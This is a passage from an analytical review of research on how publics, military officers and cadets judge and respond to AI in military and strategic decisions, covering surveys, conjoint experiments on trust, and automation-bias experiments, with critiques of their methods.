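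The differences between countries are less informative than they look in the table. Country accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in support, so two Germans chosen at random will often disagree more than the average German and the average Spaniard do. People in different countries may also use the scale differently, and Jungherr and colleagues treat the national averages as approximate. Another study does offer some evidence for China's high rating. In *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues compared the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, and also found the highest support in China.

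The averages probably overstate support, because they leave out people who had no opinion. In France, about 28 per cent of responses to these questions were "cannot assess", compared with about 7 per cent in China. People who rated none of the six uses tended to be older, female and less educated. They also saw fewer benefits in AI and objected more strongly to machines that kill on their own.

None of the six uses of AI that Jungherr and colleagues asked about is a strategic decision. A government could use satellite images of supply routes when deciding whether to go to war, but they did not ask whether AI should advise a government on starting a war, escalating one or accepting a ceasefire. Their "decision support" means help with evacuation routes, air-strike targets and attacks. A respondent who approves of all three might still object to a cabinet asking software whether to invade.

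The questions about AI in general are more relevant to strategic decisions. Respondents rated, on a seven-point scale, how strongly they agreed that AI will help governments plan for the future and manage crises more efficiently, and that people risk losing control over their lives as AI takes over more decisions. In the United States and all six European countries, they agreed more strongly with the statement about losing control. The American averages were 5.27 for that statement and 4.45 for the one about helping governments. Chinese respondents agreed more strongly that AI will help governments, with an average of 5.39, compared with 4.20 for losing control. Neither question mentioned war, and someone can think AI would make crisis management more efficient without wanting a government to use it. Still, the answers suggest that Western publics would be more doubtful about strategic AI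 than their ratings of battlefield uses imply.

### Who supports military AI

Jungherr and colleagues also examined which beliefs were associated with support for military AI. They registered their expectations before collecting the data, so they could not change them to fit the results. For each belief, the table shows the difference in average support across the six uses between people who were one point apart on that belief but alike in their other beliefs, age, gender and education.

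| Belief, measured from 1 to 7 | Expected link with support | Difference in support per point |
|---|---|---|
| AI benefits society | Positive | +0.45 |
| Military force is sometimes necessary and useful | Positive | +0.17 |
| AI poses serious risks to society | Negative | +0.10 |
| International rules and cooperation work | Negative | +0.10 |
| The major powers behave responsibly | Negative | −0.02 |
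| Machines that kill on their own are morally wrong | Negative | −0.01 (not distinguishable from zero) |

Of two otherwise similar people, the one who rates AI's benefits two points higher would on average be 0.9 points more favourable to its military use. Moral objections to lethal machines had almost no link with support across the six uses. They were linked to lower support for the system that destroys enemy units by itself, but the link between AI's perceived benefits and support for that system was about four times as strong.

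Jungherr and colleagues conclude that many people judge military AI by their opinion of AI in general. That is plausible, since few respondents will have seen a targeting system but most will have used a chatbot. A high rating for a military use may therefore be weak evidence of what people think of that particular use. If people judge AI's strategic advice the same way, they might approve of it because AI had helped them with an unrelated task, such as a tax return.

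Trust in particular countries had smaller effects. In Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, people who distrusted Russia were slightly more supportive of military AI, as were people in Britain and the United States who trusted the United States.

The link with perceived risk is more puzzling, because people who worried more about AI's risks were slightly more favourable to military AI than people who worried less but saw equal benefits in it. The risk questions covered unemployment, loss of control, manipulation of voters and threats to human existence.

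Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some respondents fear AI because they think it is powerful, and want their own country to have it because rivals will. Lushenko's officers showed the same reasoning, trusting military AI more if they thought foreign competition compelled its adoption. Another possible explanation is that people who pay attention to AI see more promise and more danger in it than people who ignore it. A survey taken at one time cannot show which explanation is right.

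A more mundane explanation is that some people choose high numbers whatever the question. Ipsos removed respondents who gave suspiciously uniform answers, but a mild preference for the upper end of the scale would be hard to detect. Such a preference could also help explain why people with more confidence in international rules were more supportive, which Jungherr and colleagues also had not expected.

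If fear of rivals explains the pattern, news that China had begun using AI to plan its wars might alarm Americans and still increase their support for doing the same. If the pattern comes from how people fill in questionnaires, it has no implications for policy. Researchers could help separate the two explanations by telling only some respondents, chosen at random, that a rival was already using such a system.

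### How much stated attitudes can tell

People's principles can differ widely from their ratings of particular systems. American respondents' agreement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control averaged 6.05 out of 7, but the same group gave an average rating of 4.31 to a machine that destroys enemy units without human intervention. Perhaps they pictured a system that shoots down missiles, since the question called it a defence system. Views on strategic decisions could easily show a similar gap. Someone who says that only people should decide on war might accept software that ranks a president's options, because the president still signs the order.

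How researchers present the choices can also affect people's answers. Jungherr and colleagues showed each person all six uses, which encourages people to rate them against one another. Each officer in Lushenko's study saw only one scenario, so they had no reason to exaggerate differences between scenarios. That makes the difference Lushenko found between tactical and strategic uses more convincing.

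Lushenko surveyed a convenience sample, made up of officers who were within reach rather than drawn at random from the armed forces. Random assignment still allows a fair comparison between scenarios within the sample, but the results can't show what share of American officers would trust a machine strategist. Lushenko calls these officers a hard test because their experience may have primed them to distrust AI. Trust among them would therefore have been more impressive than the distrust the survey found, which may exaggerate how sceptical other officers are.

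The answers are also becoming dated. Lushenko questioned the officers less than a year after ChatGPT appeared, before most of them could have seen a language model do sustained analytical work. Some may have pictured a drone with better software when they read about AI in strategy. Current models are far more capable, but that does not necessarily mean officers trust them more. The public's ratings suggest that good experiences with AI would raise support, but the lower trust among more educated officers suggests that knowing more about AI could reduce it.

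Even Ipsos's nine-country survey ended on 2 March 2026, two days before the Washington Post reported on the central role of Anthropic's model Claude in the American campaign against Iran (cited by Jungherr and colleagues). Most respondents were probably judging a use of AI that seemed more hypothetical than it does now.

Neither group had much information about how well the systems worked. Rosendorf and colleagues found that such information matters. People in all four countries they studied responded in similar ways when told about the risk of hitting the wrong target, but whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Advice on going to war has no comparable error rate, so people asked about it have to imagine how good it would be, and two officers may rate a strategic system differently because they are imagining different systems.

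Neither Lushenko's experiment nor the nine-country survey set out to sample political leaders. Officers' attitudes are still relevant, because senior officers influence which systems the armed forces buy and how they train people to use them. People make those choices in peacetime with time to think, as they do when answering a questionnaire. Lushenko's results are therefore better evidence that officers would resist adopting AI for strategic decisions than that they would ignore its advice in a crisis.

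## What makes senior officers trust a military AI system more or less

Officers who distrust one AI system may trust another that makes fewer mistakes or leaves more to people. In October 2023, when war-college officers rated the four types of warfare, Lushenko ran another experiment at the same two colleges to find out which features of a system matter to them. *AI, trust, and the war room* presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions, but the officers rated technology that troops use in war.

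### How the experiment worked

In a conjoint experiment, people judge options that each combine several features. Researchers choose the value of every feature at random, so they can work out how much each one contributed to the judgements. Market researchers have used the method since the 1970s to learn what consumers want from a product. In *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto showed how political scientists could use it to measure, for example, how a candidate's age, religion and income affect voters.

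Lushenko's officers imagined a large war in which the US Army began using a new AI-enhanced technology to fight an enemy of similar strength. They then read a description of how the army used the technology and with what results. It had nine features:

| Feature | Baseline value | Other values |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Air | Ground, space |
| Purpose | Strikes | Intelligence collection, relaying communications, protection |
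| Precision | Moderate | Substantial, maximum |
| Control | Shared between person and machine | Manual, fully autonomous |
| Civilian deaths | 0–2 | Higher ranges, including 20–22 and 200–220 |
| US soldiers saved | 0–2 | Higher ranges, including 20–22 and 200–220 |
| Contribution to the mission | Medium | Low, high |
| Regulation | None | US, international |
| Another country that uses it | Saudi Arabia | China, Russia, Turkey, France, Israel |

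An officer might read, for example, about a fully autonomous ground system that carries out strikes with maximum precision under international regulation. The system contributes greatly to the mission, saves 200–220 soldiers and kills 20–22 civilians. France also uses it.

The procedure was as follows:

1. A computer program picked one value for each feature, giving every value an equal chance.
2. The officer read the description and rated their trust in the technology from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust).
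3. The officer repeated this with new descriptions until they had rated nine.
4. Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and compared the averages for different values of each feature.

Lushenko first reported the results in January 2024 in Modern War Institute's *Trust but verify*, based on more than 800 ratings from the nearly 100 officers who gave usable answers. The officers saw only some of the thousands of possible descriptions. But because the program chose values at random, the fully autonomous systems had roughly the same mix of purposes, precision and death tolls as the systems under shared control. Any difference in how officers rated the two groups was therefore due to either the type of control or chance.

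The 800 ratings are not independent, since an officer who dislikes all military AI will give nine low scores. Lushenko allowed for this by clustering the ratings by officer when calculating the margins of error. Hainmueller and colleagues recommend that method for typical surveys, which have at least several hundred respondents, but suggest that repeatedly resampling the respondents may work better with fewer. This survey had only about 100 officers, so effects that barely reach statistical significance deserve some caution.

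The method also assumes that one description does not affect how people rate the next. That could fail here, because an officer who has just read about a system that killed hundreds of civilians might be lenient towards one that killed twenty. To check consistency, Lushenko showed officers the same scenario before and after the nine descriptions, and their answers matched 87 per cent of the time. But the officers worked quickly. Lushenko treated completion times of one to ten minutes as a sign of attention, and even ten minutes allows only about a minute per system.

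### Marginal means and average marginal component effects

A marginal mean is the average rating of all descriptions that include a particular value, whatever their other features. The marginal mean was 0.68 for systems under shared control and 0.59 for fully autonomous systems, or about 3.7 and 3.4 out of 5 on the original scale.

The average marginal component effect (AMCE) measures how much the average rating changes when one feature switches from its baseline value to another. Each combination of the other eight features would receive one average rating with full autonomy and another with shared control, the baseline. The AMCE of full autonomy is the average difference between these two ratings across all combinations, weighted by how often each combination occurs.

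Nobody could collect enough ratings to do this directly. But Lushenko's program chose each feature independently, so subtracting one marginal mean from the other gives a good estimate: 0.59 − 0.68 = −0.09. For maximum compared with moderate precision, the estimate is 0.70 − 0.59 = +0.11.

One step on the five-point scale equals 0.25 after the conversion, so an effect of −0.09 is a drop in average trust of about a third of a step. That would happen if roughly one rating in three fell by a point and the rest stayed the same. Lushenko describes the effects as changes in the probability of trust, but the officers gave ratings rather than yes-or-no answers, so −0.09 does not mean that nine per cent fewer officers trusted the system.

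An AMCE also depends on the baseline. If Lushenko had used full autonomy as the baseline, the same opinions from the officers would have given shared control an effect of +0.09. *Measuring Subgroup Preferences in Conjoint Experiments* (Leeper, Hobolt and Tilley, 2019) therefore recommends marginal means for comparing how favourable different groups are.

### What changed officers' trust

The table shows the main effects, all of which were statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

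| Change from the baseline | Effect on trust (0–1 scale) | Steps on the five-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Highest civilian deaths instead of 0–2 | −0.31 | −1.24 |
| Maximum precision instead of moderate | +0.11 | +0.44 |
| Full autonomy instead of shared control | −0.09 | −0.36 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 | +0.36 |
| Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +0.07 | +0.28 |
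| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +0.05 | +0.20 |

Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect. Systems that killed the most civilians had an average rating of 0.47, just below the middle of the scale. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,015 Israeli military personnel that also found especially strong aversion to a targeting system's advice when expected collateral damage was high.

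The size of an effect depends on how far apart the values being compared are, so these figures do not prove that officers care more about civilian deaths than about human control. Judging by one officer's comment, civilian deaths ranged from almost none to more than a thousand. Precision ranged only from moderate to maximum. Comparing 0–2 deaths with 20–22 would probably have produced a smaller effect.

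Some officers weighed civilian deaths against the lives of their own soldiers. One would accept civilian casualties if the system saved at least as many Americans. On average, though, officers rated systems lower once civilian deaths rose above 20–22, however much the system contributed to the mission.

Average trust rose from 0.59 for moderate precision to 0.62 for substantial precision and 0.70 for maximum precision, so most of the increase came in the step from substantial to maximum. If the same pattern held for software that forecasts a rival's moves, modest improvements in precision would do little to increase officers' trust.

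Officers trusted shared control most, manual operation less, and full autonomy least, so trust did not simply increase with human involvement. One officer wrote that AI should not make the final "GO/NOGO decision", and another would "never fully trust AI" but accepted that it was a big part of the future.

Lushenko also found an effect of −0.12 for fully autonomous strikes, which appears to be the total fall in trust when a strike system goes from shared control to full autonomy. If so, it is not much larger than the average fall of 0.09 across all purposes. With four equally common purposes, the average fall for the other three would be about 0.08. Much of the objection to full autonomy would then have little to do with killing, and officers might also object to an autonomous system that only gathered intelligence.

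#### Regulation

Officers trusted regulated systems more than unregulated ones. Lushenko emphasises international regulation, but the experiment does not show that officers trusted it more than US regulation. Average trust was 0.67 under international regulation and 0.66 under US regulation, a difference that chance could easily produce. The average for unregulated systems, inferred from the AMCE, was about 0.58. One officer did argue that international oversight was needed to make sure the United States complied with international law.

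The result on Congress is weaker. Officers who endorsed congressional approval for military AI trusted it more, by 0.14 on the same scale, but this was significant only at the 0.10 level. If there were no real link, chance would produce a result at least that strong up to one time in ten. Lushenko also could not assign this belief at random, and asked about it after the officers had rated the systems. Officers who are comfortable with military AI may simply also expect Congress to approve it.

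#### Rivals and platforms

Officers' trust did not clearly depend on the platform or on which other country used the technology. Average trust was about 0.65 for ground, air and space systems, and it was similar whether the other user was China, Russia or a country friendly to the United States. Some officers felt less confident when an adversary had the technology, and one said China might have developed ways to counter it.

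The result for rivals is surprising because officers in the four-type experiment tended to trust AI more if they believed that foreign competition forced the United States to adopt it. That link was only a correlation, but the conjoint experiment was also an incomplete test of competition. Every description named another country that used the technology, so officers could not compare a case where rivals had it with one where only the United States did.

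The sample was also too small to rule out a modest effect. Each of the six countries appeared in roughly 130 ratings, so a comparison between two of them would have a margin of error of about 0.06 in either direction. The study could have missed an effect as large as that of a high contribution to the mission.

#### Trust or approval

Some of these results don't fit well with Lushenko's definition of trust, which is based on expected reliability. The officers already knew how the system had performed. A system that works exactly as its designers promised but kills hundreds of civilians is reliable, but an officer can still have good reason to reject it. One officer wrote, "I distrust fielding any system" that could kill 1,000 to 2,000 civilians to save at most two soldiers, which is an objection to adopting the system whether or not it works as expected.

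Regulation raises the same problem. Rules might make a system more reliable by requiring better testing, but Lushenko also suggests that international oversight spreads the blame when something goes wrong. An officer could welcome sharing the blame without expecting the system to work any better. The ratings probably mix trust with support, which Lushenko measured separately in the other experiment.

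On average, even fully autonomous systems scored above the middle of the trust scale, so the officers were also more willing to trust these systems than Lushenko's description of them as sceptical suggests. The exact scores mean little because they depend on which systems Lushenko chose to include, but these officers seem to have trusted AI under certain conditions rather than distrusted it in general.

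In November 2023, Lushenko extended the experiment to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which prepares American students to become officers. The cadets trusted the technology more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept imprecise systems, particularly when these contributed most to the mission. Neither group had worked with the system and seen it fail, an experience that can change how much people rely on a machine.

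### Comparing two systems

Adding the effects gives an estimate of which of two systems officers would trust more. Suppose System A is fully autonomous, moderately precise and unregulated, but kills almost no civilians. System B has shared control, maximum precision and international regulation, but causes the highest number of civilian deaths. The other five features are the same.

| Feature | System A | System B | Effect of choosing B |
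|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Full autonomy | Shared | +0.09 |
| Precision | Moderate | Maximum | +0.11 |
| Regulation | None | International | +0.09 |
| Civilian deaths | 0–2 | Highest level | −0.31 |
| **Total** | | | **−0.02** |

Without the difference in civilian deaths, officers would rate System B higher by 0.29, or more than one step on the five-point scale. The deaths cancel out that advantage, so the two systems' ratings would be almost equal. Each effect has a margin of error, so the true overall difference could plausibly be from about −0.1 to +0.07.

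Adding the effects also assumes that each feature has the same effect whatever the other features are. The officers' comments contradict this. One wanted precision above 95 per cent for strike systems "without a human to hold accountable". For that officer, precision matters more when nobody is in control. An AMCE averages over such differences, so it may not be accurate for any particular system.

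Suppose full autonomy lowered trust by 0.15 for strike systems and by 0.03 for intelligence systems. If officers saw equal numbers of both, the average effect (AMCE) would be −0.09. If nine in ten of the systems they saw carried out strikes, it would be about −0.14, even though no officer's views had changed. Both averages would overstate the loss of trust in intelligence systems.

The mix of descriptions shown to participants can change a study's conclusions. *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, by de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai, reanalysed Ono and Burden's experiment on American voters. When all combinations of features were equally common, being a woman made almost no difference to a congressional candidate's support. When de la Cuesta and colleagues weighted the candidates to resemble real members of Congress, Republican women were at a disadvantage and Democratic women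 had an advantage.

Lushenko also gave all combinations an equal chance of appearing, including unlikely ones such as a communications relay that kills hundreds of civilians. Lushenko argues that such combinations reflect the uncertainty of military planning, but uncertain planners still consider some outcomes much more likely than others.

### From the battlefield to the war room

The larger problem is that the officers read about an army using a new technology in a war that had already begun. The scenario included no strategic decision, such as a government deciding whether to enter, escalate or end the war, and no machine advising a leader. The features the officers rated, such as platform and precision, describe a weapon or sensor better than they describe an adviser.

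Lushenko's earlier accounts of the experiment match the scenario more closely. The January 2024 article is about trust in AI "on the battlefield", and Lushenko's talk on the same survey that June was titled *Battlefield Trust for Human-Machine Teaming* (ANU, 2024). By June 2025, Lushenko was presenting the experiment at a conference as a study of trust in AI for strategic decisions, although what the officers had rated was the same. The 2024 and 2026 articles quote some of the same comments from officers.

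Lushenko's better defence of the link to strategy is the argument that officers' attitudes carry across the levels of war. Lushenko also points out that ground forces can determine the outcome of a large war. That is true, but so can ammunition, and an officer's opinion of a new artillery shell is not evidence about who should decide on war.

Some of these conditions may also apply to strategic decisions. An officer who wants a person to approve a strike is likely to want one to approve an invasion. Other conditions have no clear equivalent, because software that advises a president has no platform, and its precision is hard to define when it recommends a ceasefire. Civilian deaths would also mean something different, because many people may die even if the advice is sound and the war is justified.

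International regulation is one condition for trust, but governments have barely begun to regulate the use of AI in strategic decisions. Erskine and Miller call this a blind spot, since negotiations on military AI have focused on weapons and rarely considered limits on its use in decisions to go to war. A non-binding document that 61 states supported after a 2024 summit in Seoul does mention the risks of escalation and of a lower threshold for conflict. But officers still have little basis for trusting a strategic adviser because it follows international rules, since most of those rules do not yet exist.

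Even if the same conditions apply at both levels, officers may trust strategic AI much less overall, as they did in the four-type experiment. Lushenko acknowledges that others may doubt whether the results carry over and invites them to add scenarios about deterrence or ending a war to the questionnaire. Lushenko also grants that a survey does not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis, and new scenarios alone would not fix that.

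### An experiment that could settle the question

Researchers could test the claim by showing officers descriptions of the same software being used in tactical and strategic decisions. In the tactical version, the captain of a ship escorting a convoy must decide whether to fire on an approaching boat. In the strategic version, a president must decide whether to send the convoy through a blockade. Each officer would see some descriptions of each kind, in random order.

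The features would have to make sense in both decisions. They could include how often the software had been right in earlier exercises, whether it recommends an action or takes it without approval, and which rules govern it. One version should say that no other country has such software, so researchers could properly measure the effect of competition. The number of lives at risk should cover the same range in both decisions. Otherwise, officers might trust the software less in the president's decision only because more people could die.

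Researchers would then compare the effects across the two decisions. If letting the software act without approval lowered trust by 0.09 in the captain's decision and by 0.25 in the president's, the tactical result would greatly understate how much officers object to handing over strategic authority. If it lowered trust by 0.09 in both cases, and trust in the president's software was always 0.20 lower, Lushenko would be right that the same conditions matter, but anyone who used tactical ratings to predict trust in strategic AI would overestimate it by 0.20.

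Ono and Burden used a similar design in an experiment on voters, randomly telling people that the candidates were running either for president or for Congress. Being a woman reduced a candidate's chance of being chosen by about 2.4 percentage points in presidential races but only about 0.1 points in congressional ones. People can therefore judge the same feature differently when the office is more powerful, and officers might likewise judge the same feature of software differently when the software has a more powerful role.

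When people compare two options side by side, both options belong to the same decision, so *Identifying Subgroup and Context Effects in Conjoint Experiments* (2025) warns against analysing the setting as if it were just another feature. Researchers could avoid this problem by having officers rate one system at a time, as Lushenko did.

The test would need many more officers. Judging by Lushenko's margins of error, a study with 100 officers would have a good chance of detecting a difference between the tactical and strategic effects only if the difference were about 0.12 or larger. Detecting a difference of 0.05 four times in five would take nearly 600 officers. Researchers should also ask officers separately how well they expect the software to perform and whether the armed forces should adopt it. Otherwise, a low rating for a strategic adviser could be mistaken for doubt about its accuracy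 when the officer objected to giving a machine that role.

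## How people respond to a machine's advice in simulated military decisions

People in behavioural experiments have to make a choice after receiving a machine's advice, whereas officers who rate a system on a five-point scale do not have to act on their rating.

Relying too heavily on a machine's advice and wrongly rejecting it have both contributed to deaths. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries in Iraq shot down friendly aircraft in two accidents, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the accidents partly to an error in an automated decision aid and partly to a habit of relying on its automatic settings. In 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) in *What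 is Human in Judgment?*

### Switching answers after advice

Horowitz and Kahn designed an experiment that can detect both mistakes. In 2022 they tested 9,000 adults, with 1,000 from each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The procedure was as follows:

1. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail.
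2. They identified five practice aircraft with no time limit and found out after each one whether they were right.
3. In each of ten further rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft whose features the researchers had partly hidden.
4. They then received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. Some read that the adviser had gone through extensive testing and training, others that testing was still under way.
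5. They kept their first answer or switched.

No advice arrived in about one round in nine. In the other rounds, a computer randomly chose the adviser, its description and the recommendation, so the advice was right about half the time regardless of who gave it.

Because participants answered once before the advice and once after it, researchers can sort their responses whenever a machine disagreed with them:

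| First answer | Machine's advice | Person keeps the answer | Person switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Rightly rejects bad advice | Automation bias |
| Wrong | Right | Algorithm aversion | Rightly accepts good advice |

The human analyst is included for comparison. Someone who rejects correct advice from the algorithm and the analyst equally often may be stubborn or confident in their own eyesight, rather than distrusting algorithms in particular.

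Participants switched their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice, and they did not consistently prefer either adviser. They switched more often after the human's advice when the adviser had been tested extensively, but more often after the algorithm's when testing was still under way. People seem to have been more forgiving of incomplete testing in software than of incomplete training in a person. They also switched more in the harder rounds. Those who had got every practice aircraft wrong switched after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who had got them all right.

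The best-known result concerns how much people knew about AI. Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about it to be wary, people who knew a little to rely on it too much, and people who knew a lot to rely on it about as much as was warranted. This resembles the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. Horowitz and Kahn gave each participant an AI background score from 0 to 1, based on quiz answers, how much the person had heard about AI, and experience such as programming. The table shows the estimated chance of switching after AI advice.

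| Measure | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| **Combined AI background** | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn interpret the low start of the curve as algorithm aversion, the peak as automation bias and the fall as better judgement. But the curve includes every switch, even from a wrong answer to a right one, so people at the peak might be following more bad advice, more good advice or both.

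The drop to 16 per cent is also partly a product of the statistical model. The model assumes a curve with a single peak:

log-odds of switching = constant + 1.289*b* − 1.547*b*²

Here *b* is the background score, and the constant covers everything else about the person and the round. The curve peaks at a score of about 0.42, then falls to roughly 19 per cent at 0.9 and 16 per cent at 1, though nobody scored above about 0.9. The participants who knew most about AI therefore switched about as often as those who knew nothing.

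People with more AI background may have switched at better moments. Among people who had done poorly in practice, about half of the switches by those with little AI background corrected a mistake, and the other half replaced a right answer with a wrong one. For those with the most background, nearly 70 per cent of switches corrected a mistake. Compared with the curve, this difference is better evidence that knowing about AI helps people use its advice, though people who knew more about AI may also have been better at recognising aircraft.

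### West Point cadets and civilians of the same age

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course, and 236 completed the test. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
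| AI knowledge score (0–1) | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Combined AI background score (0–1) | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Switched, in all rounds with advice | 14% | 23% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, in easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not switch after correct AI advice, in the same rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

(Elsewhere the paper puts the switching rates at 6.5 and 11.6 per cent, without explaining the difference. On either set of figures, cadets switched roughly 60 per cent as often as the public.)

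Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets were less prone to automation bias than the public but just as prone to algorithm aversion, and that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups. The figures on aversion do not support this. The last two rows of the table appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, and the advice was right in only about half of those. A rate of 45 per cent would then mean that people did not switch in about 90 per cent of the rounds where the AI was right. If they were rejecting good advice in all of these rounds, their first answers must have been wrong about nine times in ten, but even the public got about half of the practice aircraft right. The figures almost certainly include many people who already agreed with the AI and had no reason to switch.

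The result on automation bias is sounder. In rounds where the AI was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimate that 18.2 per cent of the public and 8.3 per cent of cadets followed it, after adjusting for practice scores, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex. The adjustment for practice scores matters because the public did little better than chance in practice, and someone who cannot tell the aircraft apart loses nothing by taking the AI's advice.

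The reason the cadets did better is much less clear. Defense One credits their training in its headline, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026). West Point teaches every cadet about AI and about decisions in combat, but it also selects its students, and they have chosen a career in which they may have to use such systems. Every cadet in the experiment had been both selected and trained, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training was the cause.

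The groups also differed in other ways. The cadets attend an American academy and took the test in 2025, while the public came from nine countries and took it in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Knowledge of AI does not obviously explain why the cadets followed less bad advice, because AI background scores did not predict these mistakes once Kahn and colleagues had accounted for whether someone was a cadet. To isolate the effect of training, West Point could test cadets when they arrive, randomly assign some to a course on AI, and test everyone again.

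Cadets also switched more often when their adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5 per cent of the time) than when it was described as still in testing (4.6 per cent). The description made almost no difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues treat the cadets' response as a sign of calibrated trust. It would be sensible outside the laboratory, where testing is usually some evidence of reliability. In the experiment, though, both advisers were equally accurate, so the cadets were responding to a claim about reliability. A supplier could have had the same effect on them by exaggerating its testing.

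The cadets are also unusual among soldiers. Horowitz told Defense One that their training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The experiment did not test what people do when a machine fails to raise an alarm, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice. A missed alarm could matter as much as a false one to a government that relies on software to warn it of an attack.

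### When people can check the machine

How much people follow a machine's advice seems to depend heavily on whether they can see the answer for themselves. This is probably the main reason two experiments on simulated killing produced almost opposite results.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked people to direct an armed drone. Participants saw eight aerial photographs for about two-thirds of a second each, with a symbol on each marking the people in it as enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said from memory whether it showed enemies or civilians, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers had first shown them pictures of children and of the destruction after a drone strike so that they would take the task seriously.

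The robot told participants that it could make mistakes. It wasn't analysing the photographs, and it disagreed with participants at random in half the rounds. When it disagreed, the 135 students changed their identification 58 per cent of the time, and the 423 adults who took part online did so 67 per cent of the time. The students' accuracy fell from 72 per cent to 54 per cent in those rounds, and the online group's fell from 65 per cent to 41 per cent.

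Participants had little to rely on except a hazy memory, and the researchers never told them whether they or the robot had been right. Those who changed their minds had been less sure of their first answer (about 49 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 66 for those who didn't). The robot's appearance made little difference. Online participants changed their minds 68 per cent of the time for a humanoid robot that talked to them and 65 per cent for a machine that displayed its verdicts as text.

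Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, which is fair in that participants relied on a machine without evidence that its advice was good. But there was no human adviser for comparison, and unsure participants might have deferred to a stranger just as often.

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 trainee officers in Australia short films in which a stranger carrying either a gun or a harmless object, such as a phone, approached friendly soldiers. The trainees were to shoot only if they saw hostile intent. Some films had labels like those that image-recognition software adds, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels significantly changed how often the trainees, who could watch the situation for themselves, made the right decision.

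After testing 54 trainees, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues suspected that the films had been too clear for anyone to need help, so they darkened and blurred them and tested another 27. Their paper, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, reports that correct decisions fell from 78 to 69 per cent, but the labels still made no significant difference. With only 27 people, the second round could easily have missed a useful effect. The briefing had also warned the trainees that labels might be wrong. Holbrook's robot gave a similar warning about itself and people still followed its advice, so the warning alone probably does not explain why the trainees ignored the labels.

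A president considering a blockade is in a position more like the drone operators' than the Australian trainees', because she can't see a rival government's intentions on film. If people defer because they are uncertain, strategic advice from a machine could be unusually persuasive. But a president usually has strong opinions about a rival before getting any advice from software, whereas the people in these experiments had no strong opinions about the photographs.

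### A false warning of nuclear war

Early on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at a warning centre near Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported a false alarm. He thought the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with only five missiles, he knew that the satellite system was new and had faults, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the false warnings.

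People often cite Petrov's decision as a reason to keep humans involved in nuclear warning. It shows that an officer under extreme pressure can reject a machine's output for good reasons, but not how many officers would have done so. Petrov also had no authority to launch anything. His job was to judge the evidence, and his superiors and the Soviet leadership would have decided how to respond.

Tao Burga, in *AI-nuclear integration*, a summary of an undergraduate thesis, describes an experiment that put 113 people in a similar position but also gave them the decision to strike. Each participant worked through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea:

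1. They read 25 warning indicators. Some were reassuring, while others were alarming, such as a sudden silence in North Korean communications that might mean preparations for an attack.
2. Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment. They believed that a language model trained on military material had written it, but Burga had made it up.
3. Within 1 minute and 45 seconds, they estimated the chance that North Korea would launch a nuclear attack and decided whether to strike first.
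4. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched.
5. In the fifth crisis, the indicators did not look especially dangerous, but the machine put the chance of attack at 67 per cent and recommended striking first.

For one group, the machine's assessments in the four practice crises roughly matched what happened. For another, the machine made one mistake, reporting a high risk in a crisis that was plainly calm.

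| Group | Struck first in the fifth crisis | People |
|---|---|---|
| No machine | 8.8% | 3 of 34 |
| Machine with no earlier failure | 31.4% | 11 of 35 |
| Machine with one earlier failure | 9.1% | 4 of 44 |

(The numbers of people are the only ones that fit both the percentages and the total of 113.)

People were therefore more than three times as likely to start a nuclear war when a machine that had been reliable so far advised it. The machine's assessment supposedly rested only on the 25 indicators that participants could also read. Its advice seems to have worked by raising their own estimates of the danger. Across all five crises, participants tended to strike once they put the chance of attack above about 61 per cent. The machine's estimate of 67 per cent was just above that threshold, so participants who accepted it would tend to strike.

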